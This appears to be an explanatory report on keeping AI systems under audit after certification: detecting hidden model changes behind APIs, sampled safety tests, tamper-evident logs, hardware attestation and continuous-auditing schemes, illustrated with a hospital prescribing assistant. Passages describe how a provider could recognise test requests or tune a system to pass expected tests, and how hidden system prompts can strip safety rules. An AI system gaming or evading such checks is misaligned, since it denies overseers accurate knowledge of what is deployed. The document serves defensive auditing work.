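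The claimed 1,000-fold saving comes from comparing $0.14 with $146. Log-probability tracking's accuracy advantage over the algebra questions is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap widely, but it was clearly better at finding the smallest changes. The costs are based on one round of requests an hour. At that rate, the method would need about ten hours after a change to collect a full "after" sample, which is still very fast compared with a yearly audit.

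Fine-tuning with *LoRA*, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, was hard to detect with all three methods. In one model, LoRA changed the weights 250 to 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning with the same number of steps. The five models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, so the results may not hold exactly for the largest commercial models.

The researchers then monitored 189 live services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only when S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At a constant rate, a service would have a 42 per cent chance of going a year without a change. But the rate varied between providers, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, where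 the researchers tracked 19 services.

Nobody confirmed these changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with downloadable weights. The company serving such a model can alter it, though a customer might expect it to be the same everywhere.

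The method is also limited in practice because only 23 per cent of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities.

### Detection from the answers alone

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, removed the need for log probabilities by choosing the prompts more carefully. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the model's first choice.

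These prompts are useful because of *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of token. If the model's scores for the two leading tokens differ by d, then at temperature T it picks the higher-scoring one over the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). When the two are exactly tied, this is one half at any temperature. If an update then moves the scores apart by 0.01, the probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 50.2 per cent, and the tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995 per cent, and a handful of answers is enough. With an ordinary prompt, one token is well ahead, so at low temperature the model gives the same answer before and after the update and the test misses the change.

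Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal from almost any small change grows without limit if the top tokens are tied and shrinks to zero otherwise. Exact ties are common in practice, partly because computers round the scores, although in theory they should almost never occur. To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input for 73 to 78 per cent of 131 commercial services, depending on how hard they searched.

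To check for a change, the tester sends the border inputs again and compares the new answers with the recorded ones. One prompt with three new answers would be unreliable, because an unchanged model choosing between two equally likely tokens will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. The study therefore used five prompts with three answers each, or 15 requests per check, and averaged the differences.

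This method reached an AUC of 0.9 on a larger version of TinyChange, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Full hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only the answers was a better-tuned version of the method that compares the wording of longer answers, and it would cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88. Full hourly checks with log-probability tracking would cost roughly $1.40 a year, so it is about 50 times cheaper than this better-tuned version, rather than 1,000 times.

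The researchers also checked 53 live services once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight, a rate of about one change per service every five months. Together AI's published list of changes confirms one of the eight. On 29 January 2026, the company began redirecting requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model with about twice as many weights. The other seven changes remain unconfirmed, and the researchers favoured cheap services, which may change more often than the one a hospital would buy.

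### Comparison with a trusted copy

A customer who has no record from the day of the audit can compare the service with a trusted copy of the model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do this for models with downloadable weights. They send each of 100 prompts from real conversations to the service once and to their own copy 100 times. For each prompt, they score the answers by how predictable the words are to their copy, then rank the service's answer among the copy's 100. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to fall at any rank, so the ranks from the 100 prompts should be spread evenly. If the ranks bunch together, the service is probably running something else.

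The researchers also simulated a provider that swaps the model for only some requests. They averaged the test's power over every share of swapped requests from none to all. With a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a useless test would average 0.05.

| Hidden change | Average power |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 8 bits each | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| A system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules | 0.86 to 0.90 |

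Providers compress model weights to save money. The test was no better than guessing at detecting 8-bit compression in two of the three models, but it was very good at detecting the hidden system prompts, which matter much more for safety.

In a trial on real services, a rival test reported a difference for one Mistral model 100 per cent of the time, while the rank test rarely did. The service was leaving out a space at the start of each answer. After the researchers restored it, the rival test's detection rate fell to 21 per cent. A hospital that treated every alarm as a safety problem would have wasted time investigating a missing space.

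Some customers buy access through *relays*, companies that resell other firms' models and could profit by supplying a cheaper model than the one they advertise. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, detect such substitutions with five simple multiple-choice questions, such as asking the model to pick a number at random. Models differ in how often they pick each option, even when asked to choose at random. The tester asks each question 1,000 times on a trusted service and records how often each answer appears, then asks it 50 times on the relay, for a total of 250 requests per audit.

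For each question, a chi-squared test gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two services were the same. The researchers combine the five p-values by averaging tan[π(½ − p)], which is very large when p is small. A p-value of 0.001 contributes about 318, and a p-value of 0.5 contributes 0. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is about 0.005, so one question can reveal a difference even when the other four provide no evidence of one.

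The researchers tested 240 pairings of an advertised model with a substitute, drawn from 16 current models. For the four advertised models they analysed in detail, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5 per cent of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 per audit.

The results were much less consistent when the relay served the right model with altered settings. When the researchers told DeepSeek's model to answer in lower case or in a particular format, it failed at least 99% of audits. Yet DeepSeek's model and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every audit under some of the settings the researchers classed as large changes. A customer who wants to know only whether the relay is cheating would call the DeepSeek failures false alarms. An auditor would welcome them, because the system prompt is part of the verified state, but would worry about the large changes that the audits missed.

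### Why a change test is not a safety test

All four methods test whether a model's answers have changed, but not whether the model has lost a safety property. Most of the changes they detect may be harmless. A new type of chip can shift log probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues do not try to distinguish such causes from a new model. At one provider, the displayed tokens changed but the probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the software turned tokens into text.

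A change test may also miss the loss of a protection. The dose filter has nothing to block when the test prompt is the letter "x" or a request for a random number, and lowering the filter's threshold doesn't change the model's probabilities. Changing a permission doesn't affect them either, so a test sent directly to the provider's model would have missed the technician's change.

Two studies from August 2025 may show this gap in practice. Dai and colleagues saw GPT-4.1's refusals about Israel rise that month, while Chauvin and colleagues, who were recording the model's log probabilities, reported no change at any OpenAI service. A new rule that affects only certain topics would explain both results. But this evidence is only suggestive, because the two teams may have reached different versions of the model, and a small shift could have stayed below the strict alarm threshold.

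A filter can also fail when neither it nor the model has changed. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes filters built on models that reason before answering. If the hidden reasoning uses up the token limit, the filter stops before it gives a valid safety score. If the surrounding software treats a missing score as a pass, a prescription could get through just because it is long and complicated.

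A tester can learn more about safety by measuring the behaviour that matters. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares how toxic a model's answers are before and after a change. The tester sets a tolerance so that trivial shifts don't raise an alarm. The test examines answers as they arrive and can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, while controlling the overall rate of false alarms. It detected changes with hundreds of prompts, many more than the border-input method needs, but its alarms indicate a change in behaviour the hospital cares about.

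### Sampled safety testing

The simplest complement to a change test is to repeat a small part of the safety audit at regular intervals. Suppose the hospital sends its assistant the same 100 prescriptions every day, through the route its doctors use. Each prescription contains a dangerous dose for an invented patient, and an answer counts as wrong if the dose gets past the filter. At the audit, the filter let through 1 per cent of dangerous doses. The hospital sets the alarm to go off at four or more wrong answers in a day.

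If each prescription gets through independently with probability p, the chance of an alarm on a given day is

1 − Σ C(100, k) pᵏ (1 − p)^(100−k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

| True failure rate | Chance of an alarm each day | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unchanged) | 1.8% | 54 days |
| 2% | 14% | 7 days |
| 3% | 35% | 3 days |
| 5% | 74% | 1.3 days |
| 10% | 99% | 1 day |

If the failure rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the hospital has a 74 per cent chance of an alarm on the first day and a 93 per cent chance within two days. If the rate stays at 1 per cent, the hospital will still get about seven false alarms a year. Investigating only after alarms on two days in a row would reduce false alarms to about one in eight years and still detect the rise to 5 per cent in about three days on average.

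The daily test often misses small changes, but the hospital can also add up the results. Over 30 days it should see about 30 wrong answers if the failure rate is 1 per cent and about 60 if it is 2 per cent, a difference much too large to be due to chance. Comparing each total with the audit result would also reveal a decline spread over several small updates.

The calculation assumes that the 100 results are independent, but results from fixed prompts may not be. If the filter always misses the same prescription, the hospital will see that one failure every day and have fewer false alarms than the formula predicts. Fixed prompts also make changes easy to interpret, because staff can see which prescription the filter used to block. But if an update weakens the filter only for a drug that isn't on the list, repeating the same prompts won't detect the change. The hospital should therefore use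 some fixed prompts and some newly drawn from the drugs its doctors currently prescribe.

It can test permissions in a similar way by asking the assistant to change the weight of an invented patient. If the weight changes, the assistant has write access. If the assistant declines, the result is less informative, because the assistant may have write access but not have used it that time.

The fortnightly refusal tests by Dai and colleagues are already a public version of sampled testing. They cover 421 social topics in English and Chinese, and they test both chat models and a filter that OpenAI offers separately. The models refused between 1.2 and 3.9 per cent of the material. At such low rates, a change confined to one topic barely affects the total, so it helps that the researchers publish results for 52 separate categories. However, a three-day fault could easily begin and end between two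 rounds.

Nobody tests every service this way, mainly because of the cost. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that repeated tests of specific abilities are usually too expensive to cover many models and providers. One such project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. That is a lot for a volunteer watching the whole market but little for a hospital with one assistant. The hospital could run a change test every hour and repeat a larger part of the audit whenever the test raised an alarm, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest. The hospital would still need the daily safety test, because the change test could miss a weakened filter.

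### Whether a provider could recognise the tests

A provider that recognised test requests could answer them with the audited version and give everyone else a different one. A single letter sent every hour would be easy to recognise because it looks nothing like a customer's work. Chauvin and colleagues argue that treating test requests differently would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being discovered would harm the provider more than an undisclosed update would. This argument is reasonable for a large company with a reputation to protect, but weaker for a little-known reseller.

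Providers can also make a test harder without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token tests there. OpenAI's own API still allowed them, and there is no evidence that the rule was aimed at auditors.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe a harder case, in which a provider changes the system and then adjusts it until it gives the old answers to the tests the provider expects. Repeating those tests would not reveal the change, however many times the customer did so.

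Tests that resemble ordinary use partly solve the problem of providers recognising tests and responding differently. Zhu and colleagues use prompts from real conversations and send each one only once, so a provider that can't pick them out has to treat the tester like any other customer. It could still swap the model for a random share of requests, but the substitute would then answer about the same share of tests as of customer requests, and a large enough sample would reveal it. Zhu and colleagues did not try their method against a provider that knew exactly how it worked. Miao and colleagues leave the problem of relays that recognise audits to future work.

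Safety tests are harder to disguise, because few ordinary users send 100 dangerous requests a day. The hospital can disguise its tests more easily by copying the form of real prescriptions and changing only the dose. It can also send them at random times throughout the working day. It should keep part of the list secret and replace it regularly, because a supplier that has seen the same 100 prescriptions for a year may have tuned its filter to catch them, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

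## Checking the configuration from inside, and schemes for continuous auditing

An organisation with inside access can read an AI system's settings directly instead of inferring changes from its answers. Computer security staff routinely compare settings with a baseline and protect logs against alteration. Methods for proving to outsiders which AI software is running exist mostly as prototypes, and the most demanding proposals for continuously auditing AI developers are not yet feasible.

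### Comparing live settings with the baseline

The hospital can start by itself, because it controls the assistant's system prompt, permissions and dose filter even if a provider hosts the model. When the auditor finishes in January, a program copies every setting into one file in a fixed order. The file includes the text of the prompt, the filter's dose limits, the model identifier, the tools the assistant can call and the access rights of its account. The program must read each setting where it takes effect. For example, the patient database controls whether the assistant may change records, so a program that read only the assistant's own settings file would have missed the technician's change on 1 March.

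The hospital then computes the file's *cryptographic hash*, using a function that turns any file into a short number. The widely used SHA-256 function gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The auditor can print the 64 characters on the certificate. Anyone who later receives the settings file can check that it is the one the auditor approved, without the hospital having to publish its prompt.

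A program makes a fresh copy of the settings every night and compares the hashes. If they differ, it compares the two files line by line to find what changed. This would have revealed the write access within a day of 1 March instead of ten months later. A nightly comparison would still miss a permission that the technician grants each morning and revokes before evening, so the hospital should also run the comparison whenever anyone changes a setting. The alert should go to someone who cannot change permissions.

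Most alerts will concern legitimate changes, and staff may learn to ignore them, as the operators at Three Mile Island ignored their alarm lights. If the file has 500 settings and each changes legitimately once every two years, the hospital would get about 250 alerts a year, or nearly five a week. The program could check each difference against the change-control log and alert staff only when it finds no approved entry. If staff forget to record one legitimate change in twenty, they will get about 12 unnecessary alerts a year, few enough that they could investigate every alert and notice the technician's change.

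The hash stays the same if the provider replaces the model but keeps its name, or if doctors start using the assistant on a children's ward. An unchanged hash therefore does not prove that the assistant still behaves as it did, and the hospital still needs to test the assistant's answers.

### A log that nobody can alter unseen

If the technician can edit the log, he can remove the evidence of what he did. A *hash chain* makes such editing visible. The logging program calculates a hash for each entry from the entry's text and the hash before it:

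hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, and H is the hash function. If the technician deletes the entry for 1 March, the hashes of all later entries no longer match.

Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later hashes in seconds. To limit this, the hospital can send the latest hash to its auditor every evening. The technician could then rewrite only the entries made since the last hash was sent without detection. The auditor would learn nothing about patients, because nobody can practically recover the entries from the hash.

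The chain protects only what staff and programs enter in the log. If the technician switches off logging before he changes the permission, the rest of the log will still pass every check. A routine entry every minute would make the gap visible. The hospital can also compare the log with records from other systems. If the patient database shows that the assistant's account changed a patient's weight, but the log contains no grant of write access, the log is incomplete.

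### Proving to an outsider what is running

So far, an outsider has had to trust that the hospital's program reports the settings truthfully. With attestation, hardware measures the software instead. *AI Identity* (2026) describes two kinds of such hardware. A *trusted platform module* records how a computer started and how it is configured. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area where software runs isolated from the rest of the machine, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter it.

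Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used a protected area on Amazon's cloud to prove that a filter had run:

1. The developer loads the filter, together with a program that passes all messages through it. The hardware calculates a hash m of this code.
2. The developer then loads the AI agent, which can stay secret.
3. For each request x and answer r, the program calculates d = Hash(x, r). The hardware signs a document containing m and d with a key that the developer cannot read.
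4. The user checks the signature, calculates m from the published code and d from the request and answer, and compares both with the document.

If everything matches, the user knows that this exact code handled this exact answer. When the researchers altered a line of the filter's code, the checks detected the change in all 10 attempts. They also detected all 100 alterations of the signed document and all 100 of the answer.

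Running in the protected area made filtering and answering 25 to 38 per cent slower, and each proof took another tenth of a second. The server cost 19 cents an hour, or about $1,700 a year. That is 18.5 times the price of an ordinary server, but a hospital could easily afford it.

The proof covers only the code in the protected area. In the experiment, that code called Llama Guard 3, the language model the content filter relied on, but the model ran on an outside service. If that service had replaced the model, every proof would still have been valid. Llama Guard 3 also recognised only 54 per cent of the unsafe content in the test, and a dishonest developer could study the published filter and look for ways round it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the method as proof of safety.

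The hospital's proof would also have remained valid on 2 March. The dose filter's code had not changed, and the patient database, to which the technician had granted write access, was outside the protected area.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that attests the result of an audit. The auditor loads encrypted test questions and scoring code into a protected area, and the developer loads the encrypted model, so neither has to reveal its secrets to the other. After the test, the hardware signs a document linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result, and the system publishes it in a public log. When a customer later uses the model in a protected area, each answer comes with proof that the model's hash matches the audited one. With a pinned identifier, the customer has to trust the provider that the model is the audited one.

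The researchers tried this with a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests.

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Protected area on ordinary processors | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| The same number of processor cores, unprotected | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor (GPU), unprotected | $0.12 | 202 |

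Running the protected version cost about 48 times as much as running on the GPU. For an audit, the delay is a more serious problem than the cost. A test using 500,000 tokens would cost only $29 in the protected area, but it would take about 75 hours, compared with 41 minutes on the GPU. A doctor would have to wait nearly two minutes for a 200-token answer.

Most of the overhead comes from using ordinary processors, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce it to about fivefold. *PAL*M* (2026) describes an attestation method that covers both an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined has tested its software for protected evaluations on H100 GPUs with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small, non-production systems.

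Compression also weakened the audit. The compressed model answered 51 per cent of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 59 per cent for the full model on the GPU. The hardware can prove that a compressed model came from a particular full model, but not that an audit of one is valid for the other. Users must also trust the hardware maker, and researchers have found several ways to attack protected areas.

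Even perfect attestation would only prevent a provider from secretly changing the measured software. Someone would still have to judge whether an old audit applies to the new version. If a provider updates its attested software every week, the hash changes every week, and the January audit matches none of the later versions. Customers must either refuse the updates or rely on someone who has examined each one. The code change that exposed the compiler bug in Anthropic's servers in 2025 would have changed the hash, but so would every harmless update.

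### From yearly assessments to checks every few days

These techniques need a scheme that specifies who checks what, and how often. NIST SP 800-137, a 2011 guide to continuous monitoring for US federal agencies, advises checking each security control at a frequency based on its risk and how quickly it changes.

FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for these agencies, now sets maximum intervals between checks under its newer approval process, 20x. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* requires providers to check their machine-based resources at least every seven or three days, depending on the level of approval, and everything else at least every three months. Providers must treat a failed check as a security vulnerability. Periodic assessments continue alongside these checks. CoreStack's *Graphion FedRAMP 20x Persistent Validation & Assessment (PVA) Standard White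 Paper* (2025), a vendor's summary, lists an assessment at least every 12 months for the lowest level, in addition to the weekly checks.

At the failure rate assumed earlier for the hospital's filter, a check every three days would keep unavailability below 1 per cent if the check always found the fault.

FedRAMP also tries to prevent unrecorded changes. Under its *Key Security Indicators* (2026), providers should, wherever reasonable, change a system by editing files whose every version is saved and redeploying from them, rather than by altering the running system directly. If the hospital managed permissions this way, the technician's edit would leave a record, and the next deployment would normally remove any permission he added by hand.

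FedRAMP has tried its approach on real services. According to Platform28's *FedRAMP 20x Complete Guide*, another vendor's account, the first pilot received 26 complete submissions in 2025 and led to 13 approvals. AWS reports that the second phase required automated checks for at least 70 per cent of the indicators. The pilots are good evidence that companies can build such checks, but they don't show whether the services stayed secure for longer between assessments. The indicators also concern cloud security, not whether an AI model gives dangerous answers.

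### ETSI's assessment cycle for AI

ETSI, a European standards organisation, sets out a similar scheme for AI systems in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026). A company first collects the legal and other requirements that apply to its system. It turns each one into a measurement with a unit, a pass mark, a method and a frequency, and stores these measurement definitions in a file that software can read. People review and approve this file before the automatic checks begin.

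Software then gathers evidence such as logs, configuration files, records of changes and the loaded model weights. It compares the measurements with the pass marks and reports whether the system still conforms. If it doesn't, the company must fix the fault, and the next round of measurements shows whether the fix worked. A round always starts when a new model is deployed, and can also start on a scheduled date, after an update or in response to a warning sign such as a drop in performance.

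ETSI illustrates the scheme with two invented companies, so the examples aren't evidence that it catches faults in practice. In the first example, an assistant summarises customers' messages and must not reveal personal data. Software scans its logs and outputs every week and after each deployment. The assistant passes because the software finds personal data in 0.3 per cent of them, below the limit of 0.5 per cent. But if the software caught fewer than 60 per cent of the leaks and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be above the limit. ETSI requires companies to identify such sources of uncertainty, yet the sample report gives a single figure with no margin of error.

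The second invented company forecasts sales and checks every day whether its customers still resemble those in its training data. It uses the *population stability index*. If eᵢ is the original share of cases in group i and aᵢ is the current share, then

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

The index is zero if no share has changed. The company sets its limit at 0.20, and the index reaches 0.27. The system's status changes to temporarily non-conformant, and the company has eight days to retrain the model.

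The hospital could use this index to detect new uses of its assistant, which a comparison of settings would miss. Suppose 5 per cent of the prescriptions in the audit were for children, and a new ward raises their share to 20 per cent. The index would be about 0.23, above ETSI's example limit. The hospital would then know that the audit no longer matched the assistant's use, but staff would still have to test whether its doses for children were safe. They should stop relying on the assistant for children in the meantime, because eight days is too long to wait when patients could be harmed.

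ETSI's scheme also lets a company include a supplier's conformity status in its own checks. The hospital's software could query the supplier's system every day to check whether the audited model was still in use. This would remove much of the difficulty with hosted models if the supplier took part and answered truthfully.

A company can assess itself, use an outside auditor or seek certification. For certification, a certification body could monitor the evidence and automatically renew or revoke a "living certificate". But the company normally proposes the measurements and pass marks and supplies the evidence, so if an outside auditor accepts an easy pass mark at the start, the company will keep passing.

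### Who checks the monitor

Brown (2026) makes a related objection in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*. Somebody has to decide on a particular day that the measurements and pass marks are right, and the automatic cycle cannot check that decision. Brown was responding to the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which had found that large banks, insurers and pension trustees relied on dated and sample-based checks poorly suited to AI. Brown agrees but argues that monitoring software also needs independent examination.

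Brown's argument is correct, though he runs a firm that sells such examinations and so stands to gain from it. ETSI's own procedure supports the argument, because people approve the measurements once and repeat the approval only after "significant changes", a term ETSI does not define.

The monitor can also become unreliable after it has been verified. An update might stop the hospital's nightly comparison, or somebody might add the write permission to the baseline to silence an alert. In either case staff would see no alerts, just as if nothing had changed. Because such a failure is hidden, the monitor needs a proof test, as a shutdown valve does. Once a month, the auditor could change a harmless setting without warning and see whether the alert arrives. The auditor should also keep a hash of the approved baseline, so that nobody at the hospital can alter it unnoticed.

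An occasional check by a person can be enough for a monitor that only compares two files, because such a program is much simpler than an AI assistant and less likely to change. This avoids the need for an endless series of monitors checking other monitors. The argument is weaker when the monitor is an AI model that judges the assistant's answers, because its behaviour can change in all the same ways as the assistant's.

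### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

The hospital can monitor only its own part of the system, so it also depends on someone to examine the provider. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies that develop frontier models, at four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs). Auditors at higher levels see more and rely less on trust.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Rough cost | When it might be feasible |
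|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model through its API, with filters on or off; some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Several systems in more depth; logs, safety documents and staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their internal workings, and any company decision | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
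| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with hardware attestation and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels depend on significant investment starting soon. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. Early pilots had taken place only at AAL-1, where auditors still accept much of what the company says and their conclusions soon go out of date.

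At AAL-2, auditors also check that the model they test is the one the company deploys, using statistical signatures like those in the outside tests already described. At AAL-3, they monitor behaviour and deployments automatically, so they should notice most changes that undermine an earlier finding. AAL-4 is meant to withstand deliberate deception. Auditors would use logs that nobody can alter without being detected, and would take apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering.

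The proposal matches the frequency of checks to how quickly each part of a company changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs and releases when they happen, and monitor configuration and API behaviour automatically. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) give a similar order in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They judge that findings about a model become outdated fastest because new jailbreaks keep appearing, findings about access controls and logging last longer, and findings about governance last longest. That seems a sensible default, but a board can abolish a release rule in an afternoon, so such decisions should also trigger a review.

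Under the proposal, each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of them changed materially, the certificate would be suspended or downgraded until an auditor reviewed the change. This is expiry by event, but changes would be detected automatically, so it would depend less on the company noticing and admitting them.

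The proposal still needs an agreed threshold for material changes. Routine updates will keep suspending the certificate if the threshold is too low, and customers will stop taking suspensions seriously, but harmful changes will pass if it is too high. The hospital could avoid part of the problem by fixing its own thresholds at the time of the audit. For example, the result could be suspended at once if any permission is widened, or if the dose filter misses more than 3 per cent of dangerous prescriptions in a repeat test. These limits would be somewhat arbitrary, but nobody could adjust them afterwards to excuse a change.

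Auditors with deep access might leak model weights or other secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest having them work on company premises or in secure test environments. Gomez and colleagues examine another option, an internal audit department that reports directly to the company's board. Its staff can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company and can keep checking between external audits, but outsiders have more reason to doubt their independence.

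A single hospital could hardly justify spending $300,000 to audit its provider, but if a thousand customers shared the cost, each would pay $300. The audit would cover only what the provider controls, so every hospital would still have to check its own prompt, filter and permissions.
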